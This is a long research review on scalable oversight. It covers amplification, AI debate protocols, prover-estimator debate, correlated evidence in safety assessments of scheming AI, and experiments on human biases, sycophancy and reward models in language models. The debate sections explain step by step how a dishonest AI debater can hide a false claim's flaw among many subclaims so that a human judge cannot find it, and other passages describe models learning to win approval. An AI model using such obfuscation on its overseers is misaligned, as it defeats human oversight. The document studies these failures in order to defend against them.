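Yudkowsky doubted that people's good intentions would still guide a project once it was split into small tasks. He imagined a bureaucracy whose staff each work for a single day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole project. Together they might design something none of them understands, and they couldn't use their good judgment to prevent consequences they don't see. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful process without knowing it. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can safely divide intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

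Yudkowsky also asked how quickly safety disappears as imitation becomes less exact. A slightly less clever copy of a trustworthy person would probably be safe, but a copy that people merely can't tell from the original could differ from it in any way they can't detect. He expected training to produce agents that mostly do what their trainers intended but have odd flaws, and he saw no reason to expect a large system of such agents to behave well.

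Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He planned to have a smarter overseer examine how a weaker model reached its answers, and to search separately for situations where the model would behave badly. He accepted that his approach would probably fail if either proved impossible.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the game of Go is more directly about human error. DeepMind's AlphaGo searched ahead for good moves, trained a network to predict what the search would find, and searched again with the improved network. The rules of Go determined who had won, so the program had an outside check on its progress. Suppose a network plays somewhat better when given more time but has no such check. If it is trained on the answers it reaches with more time, it moves towards whatever answer it would eventually settle on, whether or not that answer is right.

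Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a serious limit, because he expected people's answers to become good enough eventually. The framing experiments give some reason to doubt this, since people who start from different wordings may settle on different answers however long they think.

### Flaws that grow from round to round

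Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, criticised the idea that alignment can be preserved from one model to the next. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out that an AI may behave well only because it lacks the power to do otherwise. For example, a robot that moves boxes might be safe as long as it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead. Each round gives the model harder tasks and more options, so its good behaviour in one round is weak evidence that it will behave well in the next.

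A reader of a later post by Armstrong gave an example of a flaw that is harmless at first. In the example, an AI uses one watt of power and each improved version uses ten times as much as the last. Nobody would object to the first few versions, but after ten rounds the AI uses ten gigawatts.

Christiano replied that an aligned model, in his sense, must also judge its successor in a way that preserves alignment. Armstrong accepted that this definition carries over from one round to the next, but he found it much less obvious that people could meet it at the start. Another reader pointed out that small risks add up. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds is about 90%, and through 1,000 rounds only about 37%. Smaller improvements may make each round safer, but they require more rounds.

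Armstrong's critique also addresses inconsistent judgment. A person who directs powerful assistants depends on their summaries and forecasts, whose phrasing can change the person's decision. A bias that all the assistants share is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire. When the person's values conflict, the person will settle the conflict however seems right at the time and may forget some values altogether. The next model then learns the result. Armstrong describes the process as a random walk through possible minds.

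One reply is that the model only needs to learn to be helpful and leave people in control, which AI safety researchers call corrigibility, rather than learn people's values exactly. Small errors in learning corrigibility may do less harm than small errors in learning values. Armstrong answered that corrigibility doesn't resolve the inconsistency of human values. It would help with random lapses by letting people revisit careless choices, but it would help much less if the model's wording determined what they chose each time.

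He also describes how a seemingly harmless habit could introduce optimisation pressure. Suppose the person asks several assistants for a plan and stops as soon as one offers something acceptable. Distillation then produces a model that finds acceptable plans faster, and after a few more rounds the models may be very good at winning the person's approval. This objection seems more damaging to Christiano's case than the others, because his case depends on keeping such pressure out. Armstrong thought developers could patch any particular example but might never know whether they had found them all.

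### Debate and arguments with hidden flaws

Debate is an oversight method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and they repeat this until they reach a question small enough for the judge to decide, so the judge doesn't have to read a complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a complete argument that a person could check may be far too long to write out, even if the AI reached its conclusion in a few steps of its own.

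Early theory implied that honest debaters could win even if the full argument was exponentially long, provided that a person could understand each step. But the proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither knows where the fatal error is.

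A debater can hide the flaw in an argument for a false claim F by splitting the argument into many small claims. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

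The honest debater can only say that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long honest argument, and the judge can barely tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers chose to be extremely hard to factor. One debater presents a mathematical test which shows that it has smaller factors. The other picks some number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to know something about the factors to say which. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the test.)

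An unreliable judge makes the problem worse. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly mapped out, the debaters barely disagreed about the final small claims, with the widest gap between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to side with the honest debater, and a judge who is wrong one time in 20 can't provide that confidence in a single verdict. Repeated verdicts could help if the errors were random.

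Barnes noted in reply to a reader that amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may break a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and the resulting tree of answers can look like a sound one until somebody examines the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

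### What prover-estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the debate game so that nobody has to find the hidden flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Rewards grow so fast that Alice gains more from catching Bob in one round than she could have earned in all the earlier rounds combined.

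If Alice hides one false claim among 1,024, Bob doesn't need to know which one it is to find estimates that she can't beat. The proof shows that he can find them with about as much computation as she uses. Her guesses about the direction of his errors are then no better than a coin flip, and her expected reward is close to zero. This result, called *soundness*, means that an honest estimator defeats a dishonest prover on average.

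The other result, *completeness*, is that an honest prover can always win against a dishonest estimator. It assumes stability, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims.

A chain of 20 necessary steps fails this test. If each step is 99% likely to be true and independent of the others, the conclusion is 82% likely. If Bob lowers every estimate to 95%, that falls to 36%. He can therefore reject a true conclusion by moving each estimate only four percentage points, which is too little for Alice to earn much by catching him. If the conclusion instead follows from any 11 of 21 independent pieces of evidence, it is almost certain at either estimate. The proof that stable arguments exist uses the same idea, a form of majority voting that the mathematician John von Neumann introduced to correct errors in computation.

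The protocol is safe even when Alice has no stable argument, because it then rejects her claim, even if the claim is true. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether people can tell when pieces of evidence are independent. Barnes called the mathematics impressive but didn't think it should change anyone's view much. She thought the problem had always been recognising long honest arguments, since anyone can avoid dishonest ones by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The proof assumes that Bob is roughly as capable as Alice, and a much stronger prover could hide things from him.

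An inconsistent judge creates a further difficulty. A reader of the proposal asked what happens if people always judge gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose wordings that lead the judge to give contradictory answers. Bob must then either copy the judge and contradict himself, or stay consistent and disagree with the judge on some point, where Alice can win. Geoffrey Irving, an inventor of debate who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, replied that systematic bias breaks an earlier part of the argument. Debate is a shortcut to the result of a full discussion in which people judge every branch, and if those people are biased, the full discussion can reach the wrong answer too.

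Attempts to train models this way have had mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still report misaligned incentives. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is more encouraging. When researchers trained a single model on an AI judge's scores for mathematics answers, the scores kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate could reduce this problem. Neither experiment involved a human judge.

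### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

Random and systematic errors by the judge need different treatment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to "wash out" during training. They worry only about systematic errors, which could arise because people are wrong about the facts or because the model that stands in for them during training is wrong about what they would say. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest things to secure.

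They also suggest debating an important research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a false paper passes one debate in five, and the debates are independent, it passes five in a row only 0.03% of the time. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the paper passes because of a bias that affects the judge every time.

In 2025 Irving proposed a way to deal with judges who are wrong in places that nobody can identify. It works as follows.

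1. Assume that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, for questions drawn from some distribution μ.
2. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
4. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

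If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If people are wrong about ten questions or fewer, Bob can correct every mistake, and Alice can't use one to win with a false claim. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so a true claim that depends on a single question will lose, while one that follows from the right answers to any 11 of 21 questions will survive.

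With a realistic number of questions, Bob can't write his rule down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff decides whether to reject each question and is reset every time, so his answers can't depend on how the debate is going. He is also given a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter, and this could be very hard.

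The choice of μ matters because debaters don't ask typical questions. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the discussion into that 1%. Cliff would then have to reject most of what the judge sees. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they can't assume that people answer those questions as accurately as ordinary ones. In its research agenda, UK AISI raises a related worry about the trained model, that an error rate of ε is much less reassuring if a capable model can choose where its errors fall.

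Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Irving answered that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce better answers for comparison. Failing that, he would raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". Neither answer fully meets the objection. A larger team can't reveal an error that its members share, and the second method sets ε about as high as it can go while the system remains useful, which may still be too low.

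Dai also suspected that the rule might give Bob too much power. If ε applies to all possible questions, those relevant to any one dispute may be such a small fraction that Bob could overrule all of them. Few true claims on a narrow subject might then survive.

### Combining correlated judgments

People could judge every small question correctly and still combine the answers badly. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about safety assessments, in which researchers estimate the chance that a new AI is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the AI is safe. If the papers share a false assumption, all ten may be misleading.

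Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. A paper always gives a favourable result if the AI is safe, and does so half the time if it is scheming. Ten independent favourable papers then reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case every paper is favourable whatever the AI is like. The probability of ten favourable papers from a scheming AI is

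0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.201,

and the chance of scheming is 0.201 / 1.201, or about 17%. A thousand more papers of the same kind would hardly change it.

Correlations of this sort can come from the AI agents that do the research, since copies have the same weights and training. They can also come from biases that human reviewers share, and from common methods and concepts. Some are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder to spot, because three results can depend on one another even when every pair looks independent. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't fail together.

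Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't address how to combine evidence that may not be independent. Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. But a safety assessment has to combine many probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on how they are related. Prover-estimator debate does use probabilities, but its proof that stable arguments exist relies on the evidence being independent, which it may not be in a safety assessment.

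They mention that Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which, might help. Another approach is to base the assessment on a few key papers, whose connections people could examine more easily. But if an AI agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgment about which evidence matters.

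## Experiments on whether trained models inherit human biases

An AI system that helps people weigh evidence can correct their biases only if it does not share them. To find out whether language models share human biases, researchers have given them the tasks that psychologists use to reveal those biases in people. The most useful experiments also test people on the same questions, so that researchers can tell whether a model copies a human bias, exaggerates it, lacks it, or has one that people don't.

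### Moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of four studies, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. They also answered nine questions that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

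*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. This held whether or not the action broke a moral rule. People also tend to prefer inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. On the questions about groups, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did.

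The models also had a bias towards answering "no", which people lacked. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether they should stay on the call instead, so the advice reversed with the wording. People's answers shifted somewhat with the wording but did not lean towards "no". The models showed both biases again in a study with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in another that used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

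A model can show a stronger omission bias than people even if training didn't add to the human bias, because low-temperature sampling can exaggerate whatever most people choose. The lean towards "no" is harder to explain as imitation, because the people in these studies didn't have it.

### What a yes or a no measures

A yes-or-no answer combines the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position in the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by asking whether a model approved or opposed an action, switching the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas.

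With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose breaking a moral rule for the greater good when that answer required a "yes" than when it required a "no". The word itself accounted for 70 of those points. The other 21 came from the answer's position, because the model also favoured whichever option came last. With neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no", the model had almost no preference for accepting or rejecting what the question proposed.

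GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its gap between the two questions was only 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero, so it would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. But with neutral labels it strongly favoured accepting whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This looks more like a known human bias, the tendency to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. One estimate puts the effect in people at about 10%.

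Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five older models for the human tendency to agree, using questions about legal texts, and concluded that in English they lean towards the word "no" whatever it means. The counts suggest instead that the models tend to reject an option when the question names only that one. When the question named two options, GPT-4o chose the first 2,129 times out of 3,394. A consistent model would have said "yes" 2,129 times when asked whether that option was right, and "no" 2,129 times when asked whether it disagreed with it. GPT-4o did so only 1,249 and 1,476 times. It therefore rejected the option more often under both wordings, even though this meant saying "yes" to the second. The other four models did the same. Under either interpretation, the models did not show the human tendency to agree.

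Small formatting changes can also create an apparent moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers, and they therefore rejected earlier conclusions about models' moral views.

Huang also had the models answer in their own words and used other models to classify the decisions. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions correlated at 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions. So the models' judgments were fairly stable, but the yes-or-no format partly hid this. That format doesn't explain the omission bias, which persisted when Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas.

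### Tests of many biases at once

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenarios they wrote with psychologists. Averaged over the eight biases, the models gave the biased answer between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. They did fairly well on confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) but badly on representativeness, which includes guessing people's jobs from their clothes.

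These rates are hard to compare with human ones because the main results include no human sample. Some answers counted as biased are also not clearly so. In one example, a person can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the 100 coins counts as bias because the gamble is worth 150 on average, but it may show only a dislike of risk. In another example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as a framing effect, but it could also be an arithmetic error.

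Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used 30 pairs of prompts, with the prompts in each pair differing only in a detail that shouldn't matter. The pairs came from a benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built to test models for 30 biases. The table shows scores averaged over seven models. A score of 1 is the largest possible shift in the direction people usually show, and −1 is the largest possible shift in the opposite direction.

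| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards a number they have just seen | +0.16 |
| Availability | Overrate the chance of events that come easily to mind | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing in a failing project | −0.07 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Framing | Change their choice with the wording | −0.34 |
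| Loss aversion | Weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain | −0.59 |

Only the results for anchoring and framing were consistent enough across the five items per bias to be statistically reliable. A negative score still means that the model responded to an irrelevant detail. One possible explanation for negative scores is that training against well-known biases overcorrected them. For loss aversion, a simpler possibility is that the model just maximised average winnings, which would produce the same result.

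Still, in all seven models, four of the biases were the reverse of the human ones, whereas Malberg and colleagues had found human-like biases with the same benchmark. The newer models may be different, but a scoring error could also have reversed the results in every model. Testing people on the same 30 items would have exposed such an error.

### Capability and reasoning

Larger models resisted bias better in Knipper and colleagues' tests, but the improvement leveled off. Qwen 2.5 avoided the biased answer 43% of the time with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 69% of the time with either 32 billion or 72 billion. Training models to reason also helped, mostly with framing. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning avoided the framing error 87% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary Qwen 2.5 of the same size. On the other seven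 biases, its advantage was at most 11 percentage points.

The 2026 evidence is mixed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had found on classic tests of bias, but those tests are well known and the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) found that an earlier message from a biased user raised bias scores less in more capable models. The increase was 0.019 in GPT-4o and 0.086 in the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

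Kraishan found no benefit from reasoning. Reasoning models scored slightly worse than their counterparts without reasoning in all four families, by an average of 0.031, which could easily be chance. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. But the models reasoned only briefly, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that reason for many pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens (pieces of words) on average even when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120.

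In Huang's experiment, reasoning reduced some biases but not others. It shrank Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the preference for a position but not the preference for a word. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to accept what the question proposed fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its gap between the two questions stayed the same. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its biases, and some of the newest models had the largest hidden biases.

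Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, go further and argue that many biases have grown from one generation of models to the next. Their paper is a commentary with no new experiment, and most of its evidence concerns social biases, such as those about race and weight. They blame alignment training, which they say teaches models to give unbiased answers while the underlying associations still affect their decisions. For example, several models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but assigned lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English than to people who said the same thing in Standard American English. If they are right, a model that improves on familiar tests may have learned to give unbiased answers without becoming less biased in its decisions.

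### Models that exchange training data

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions from a smaller set of examples. A bias could enter at either stage.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping instruction data between models, a method they call *cross-tuning*. They chose two open models, T5 and OLMo, whose fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. On belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, fine-tuned T5 scored +0.50 and fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32. They then fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, and scored all the resulting models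 on 32 biases.

To test whether biases come from pretraining or instruction data, the researchers examined which of the two models with similar bias scores tended to share. They used a silhouette score, which is 1 when two groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Belief bias scores stayed positive for most T5 models and negative for most OLMo models after the exchange of instruction data. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

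Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a weak separation. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture as well as training text, so the text may not be the whole cause. All the models are small and old by 2026 standards.

The last of Cheung and colleagues' studies seems to be evidence against the idea that models inherit biases from human data. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chat model and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

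The two results can both be true. The belief bias scores of T5 and OLMo were close to zero before fine-tuning, so the biases appeared only afterward. Pretraining seems to have determined which way each model would be biased once it learned to follow instructions. The cross-tuning experiment also swapped only example answers, so it did not test training on approval, the stage that Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, blames for the biases in chat models.

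Maier argues that asking people to rate a chatbot's answers is not enough to detect such biases. This is likely because a rater usually sees only one version of a question. For example, "no" may be a sensible, cautious answer both to whether you should leave the call and to whether you should stay on it. Raters could approve each answer without any of them seeing that the two conflict.

### Biases that reward models copy and exaggerate

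Reward models allow a more direct comparison, because they learn from human choices and then make the same kind of choice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on a widely used collection of preferences, along with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version was longer, vaguer, heavier in jargon, more in agreement with the user, or formatted as a list, while the content stayed roughly the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

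| Feature | Reward models compared with people | How often they disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Chose the list about as often as people did | About 15% |
| Agreement with the user | Chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did | 41% |
| Jargon | Chose jargon much more often | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | Chose the vague answer much more often | Over 50% |

The preference for lists appears to be copied from people. They chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one answer had one, and they also preferred lists in the rewritten pairs.

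The reward models disagreed with people about jargon and vagueness more than half the time. In the training data, when only one answer used jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When the rewritten pairs differed almost only in jargon, people liked it less. Perhaps the annotators wanted the expertise that often accompanies jargon, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. If so, the models' preference reflects a mistake about why people chose those answers, rather than an inherited human bias. Averaging the judgments of more annotators would not correct this mistake, because jargon and expertise would still appear together in the data.

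The reward models' rate of choosing agreeable answers was close to people's, but this is weak evidence of copying. People chose the agreeable answer about half the time. A reward model that ignored their judgments would therefore disagree with them on about 50% of pairs, not much more than the 41% that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. The AI judges clearly exaggerated this preference, choosing the agreeable answer 75% to 85% of the time. They also favoured long and vague answers more than people did. (The reward models chose longer answers about 60% of the time.)

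Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models'. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small patterns in the data. Part of this effect may come from counting which answer scores higher and ignoring the size of the gap. If people choose jargon 54.4% of the time, the best-fitting score gap is only ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this gap would still score the answer with jargon higher in *every* pair that differed in nothing else, so counting can make an accurately learned slight preference look extreme. Even so, optimising for the score could exaggerate the preference.

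### Sycophancy, early and recent

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear. In 2023, Perez and colleagues measured this with test questions that a model had written. Sharma and colleagues then compared a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the user had revealed an opinion. The best score on these early scales was zero, so they could not detect whether a model had begun to resist its users' opinions.

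In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models, including some from the autumn of 2026, on a scale that can show agreement rising or falling. The models answered questions about 20 personal decisions between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. When asked "Is Luna the better choice?", they said yes 48% of the time on average. This fell to 41% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" but rose to 68% when "maybe?" replaced "right?". The table shows how many percentage points "right?" added to agreement in each model family.

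| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.5-Turbo: +4 | 6.1-Sol: −28 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: +7 | Sonnet 5.5: −39 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: +4 | 3.8 Flash: −9 |
| Grok | 4.20: +5 | 4.7: −3 |
| Qwen | 2.5-72B: +16 | 3.8-2.4T: −5 |
| DeepSeek | R1: 0 | v4-Pro: +4 |

By this measure, sycophancy has turned into resistance in every family except DeepSeek, but the improvement depends on the user's wording. When the user said, "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after "I've settled on". Both phrases reveal the same preference, so the model seems to have learned to resist particular wording rather than to ignore what the user wants to hear. The trend across generations also disappeared when the neutral question was "Should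 I go with Luna?", because both old and new models then agreed less often after "right?".

Parikh also tested four open models at successive stages of training. After pretraining, the models agreed no more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but by the end of training they agreed 10 to 28 points more. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of saying "I've settled on" rose from 19 to 42 points when the model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is good evidence that preference training can strengthen a tendency to agree, as the theory of sycophancy predicts. It doesn't show that the people behind the preferences wanted agreement, since nobody measured their biases and the AI judges in Bharadwaj's experiment favored agreement far more than people did.

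### Telling imitation apart from other causes

A bias that appears in both people and models may have a different cause in each. Anchoring is the only bias in Kraishan's experiment that ran in the same direction as in humans. Imitation could explain it, but so could the fact that in ordinary writing, a number just before a question is often relevant to the answer. A system trained to predict text could learn to use such numbers even if no human writer had ever been biased by one.

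Several of these designs rule out particular explanations. Changing the order and labels, as Huang did, shows whether a bias comes from the judgment or from the format of the question. Giving people the same items, as Cheung and colleagues did, shows whether there is a human bias to copy. Cross-tuning and tests at each stage of training show when a bias enters a model, but not whether it came from people. Bharadwaj's rewritten pairs come closest to showing whether a model copied a human preference or misread it, because they compare a reward model with human judgments about a single feature.

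Some model biases do not come from people. Besides the lean towards "no", Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite models' preference for text written by other models, and biases that models developed towards invented social groups that could not have appeared in their training data. Centaur, by contrast, learned directly from people's choices and did not show the chat model's strong biases. Copying people more closely seems to have made the model more consistent, at least for the yes–no bias.

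None of these experiments measured the biases of the people whose judgments trained the models. A direct test would train two copies of one pretrained model on ratings of the same answers, one using ratings from people with a measured bias and the other using ratings from people without it. If only the first copy acquired the bias, imitation would be the likely cause. If both did, the bias would have another cause, and choosing less biased annotators would not remove it.

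## Trials in which people oversee AI answers with assistance

If annotators' biases get into the training data, developers can look for less biased annotators or help the ones they have. An annotator could question the AI, read arguments for two competing answers, or look at evidence another AI has found. Scalable oversight is the study of methods like these, which aim to let people judge AI work they can't reliably evaluate unaided.

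Most trials use questions with known answers that participants can't easily work out, because they lack the expertise or haven't read the relevant text. Participants judge answers with or without help, and researchers count how often the participants are right. Because the correct answers are known, researchers can measure systematic error as well as noise.

The result also has to be compared with simple deference, since someone who accepts everything an AI says will be right exactly as often as the AI. Suppose there are two options per question, the AI is right on a share a of them, and the judge accepts a share h of its right answers and catches a share c of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is

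a·h + (1 − a)·c,

which is higher than the AI's only if

c > (1 − h) × a/(1 − a).

To be more accurate than someone who always accepts the AI's answer, a judge must be more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one if the AI is right half the time. The judge must be more than three times as likely to do so if the AI is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time. A judge who falls short of this may still catch some useful errors, but one who always defers catches none, and a model can't learn anything from verdicts that are the same for right and wrong answers.

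### Questioning an unreliable model

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic reported an encouraging early trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions much better than either the model or unaided people. The questions either tested factual knowledge or were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

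In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts. On the factual questions, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when they ended in a right answer and 5.6 when they ended in a wrong one. People who asked the model nothing did best. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in the questions about stories.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time both on those questions and on the others. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, better than either alone, even though the person catches no errors on unfamiliar questions. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%, and the person adds only 1.5 percentage points instead of 9.

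The transcripts don't prove that people did this. They may have talked longer about harder questions, which they would have got wrong more often anyway. The strategy also can't explain the gains on the stories, where participants had no knowledge of their own to use.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

For a preliminary study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from memory. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation.

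The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right significantly less often, at 69%. People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from either figure.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that reading both arguments helped participants when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned to test this. Each participant got exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers. At that rate, they would have had to catch more than 54% of its wrong answers to be more accurate than the model. In 20 of the 72 cases where participants did catch the error, the model itself had supported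 the right option during the conversation, so these catches owed little to the participants' scrutiny.

The main study was more realistic. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking.

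The guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did significantly worse, but this difference did not recur in the second wave.

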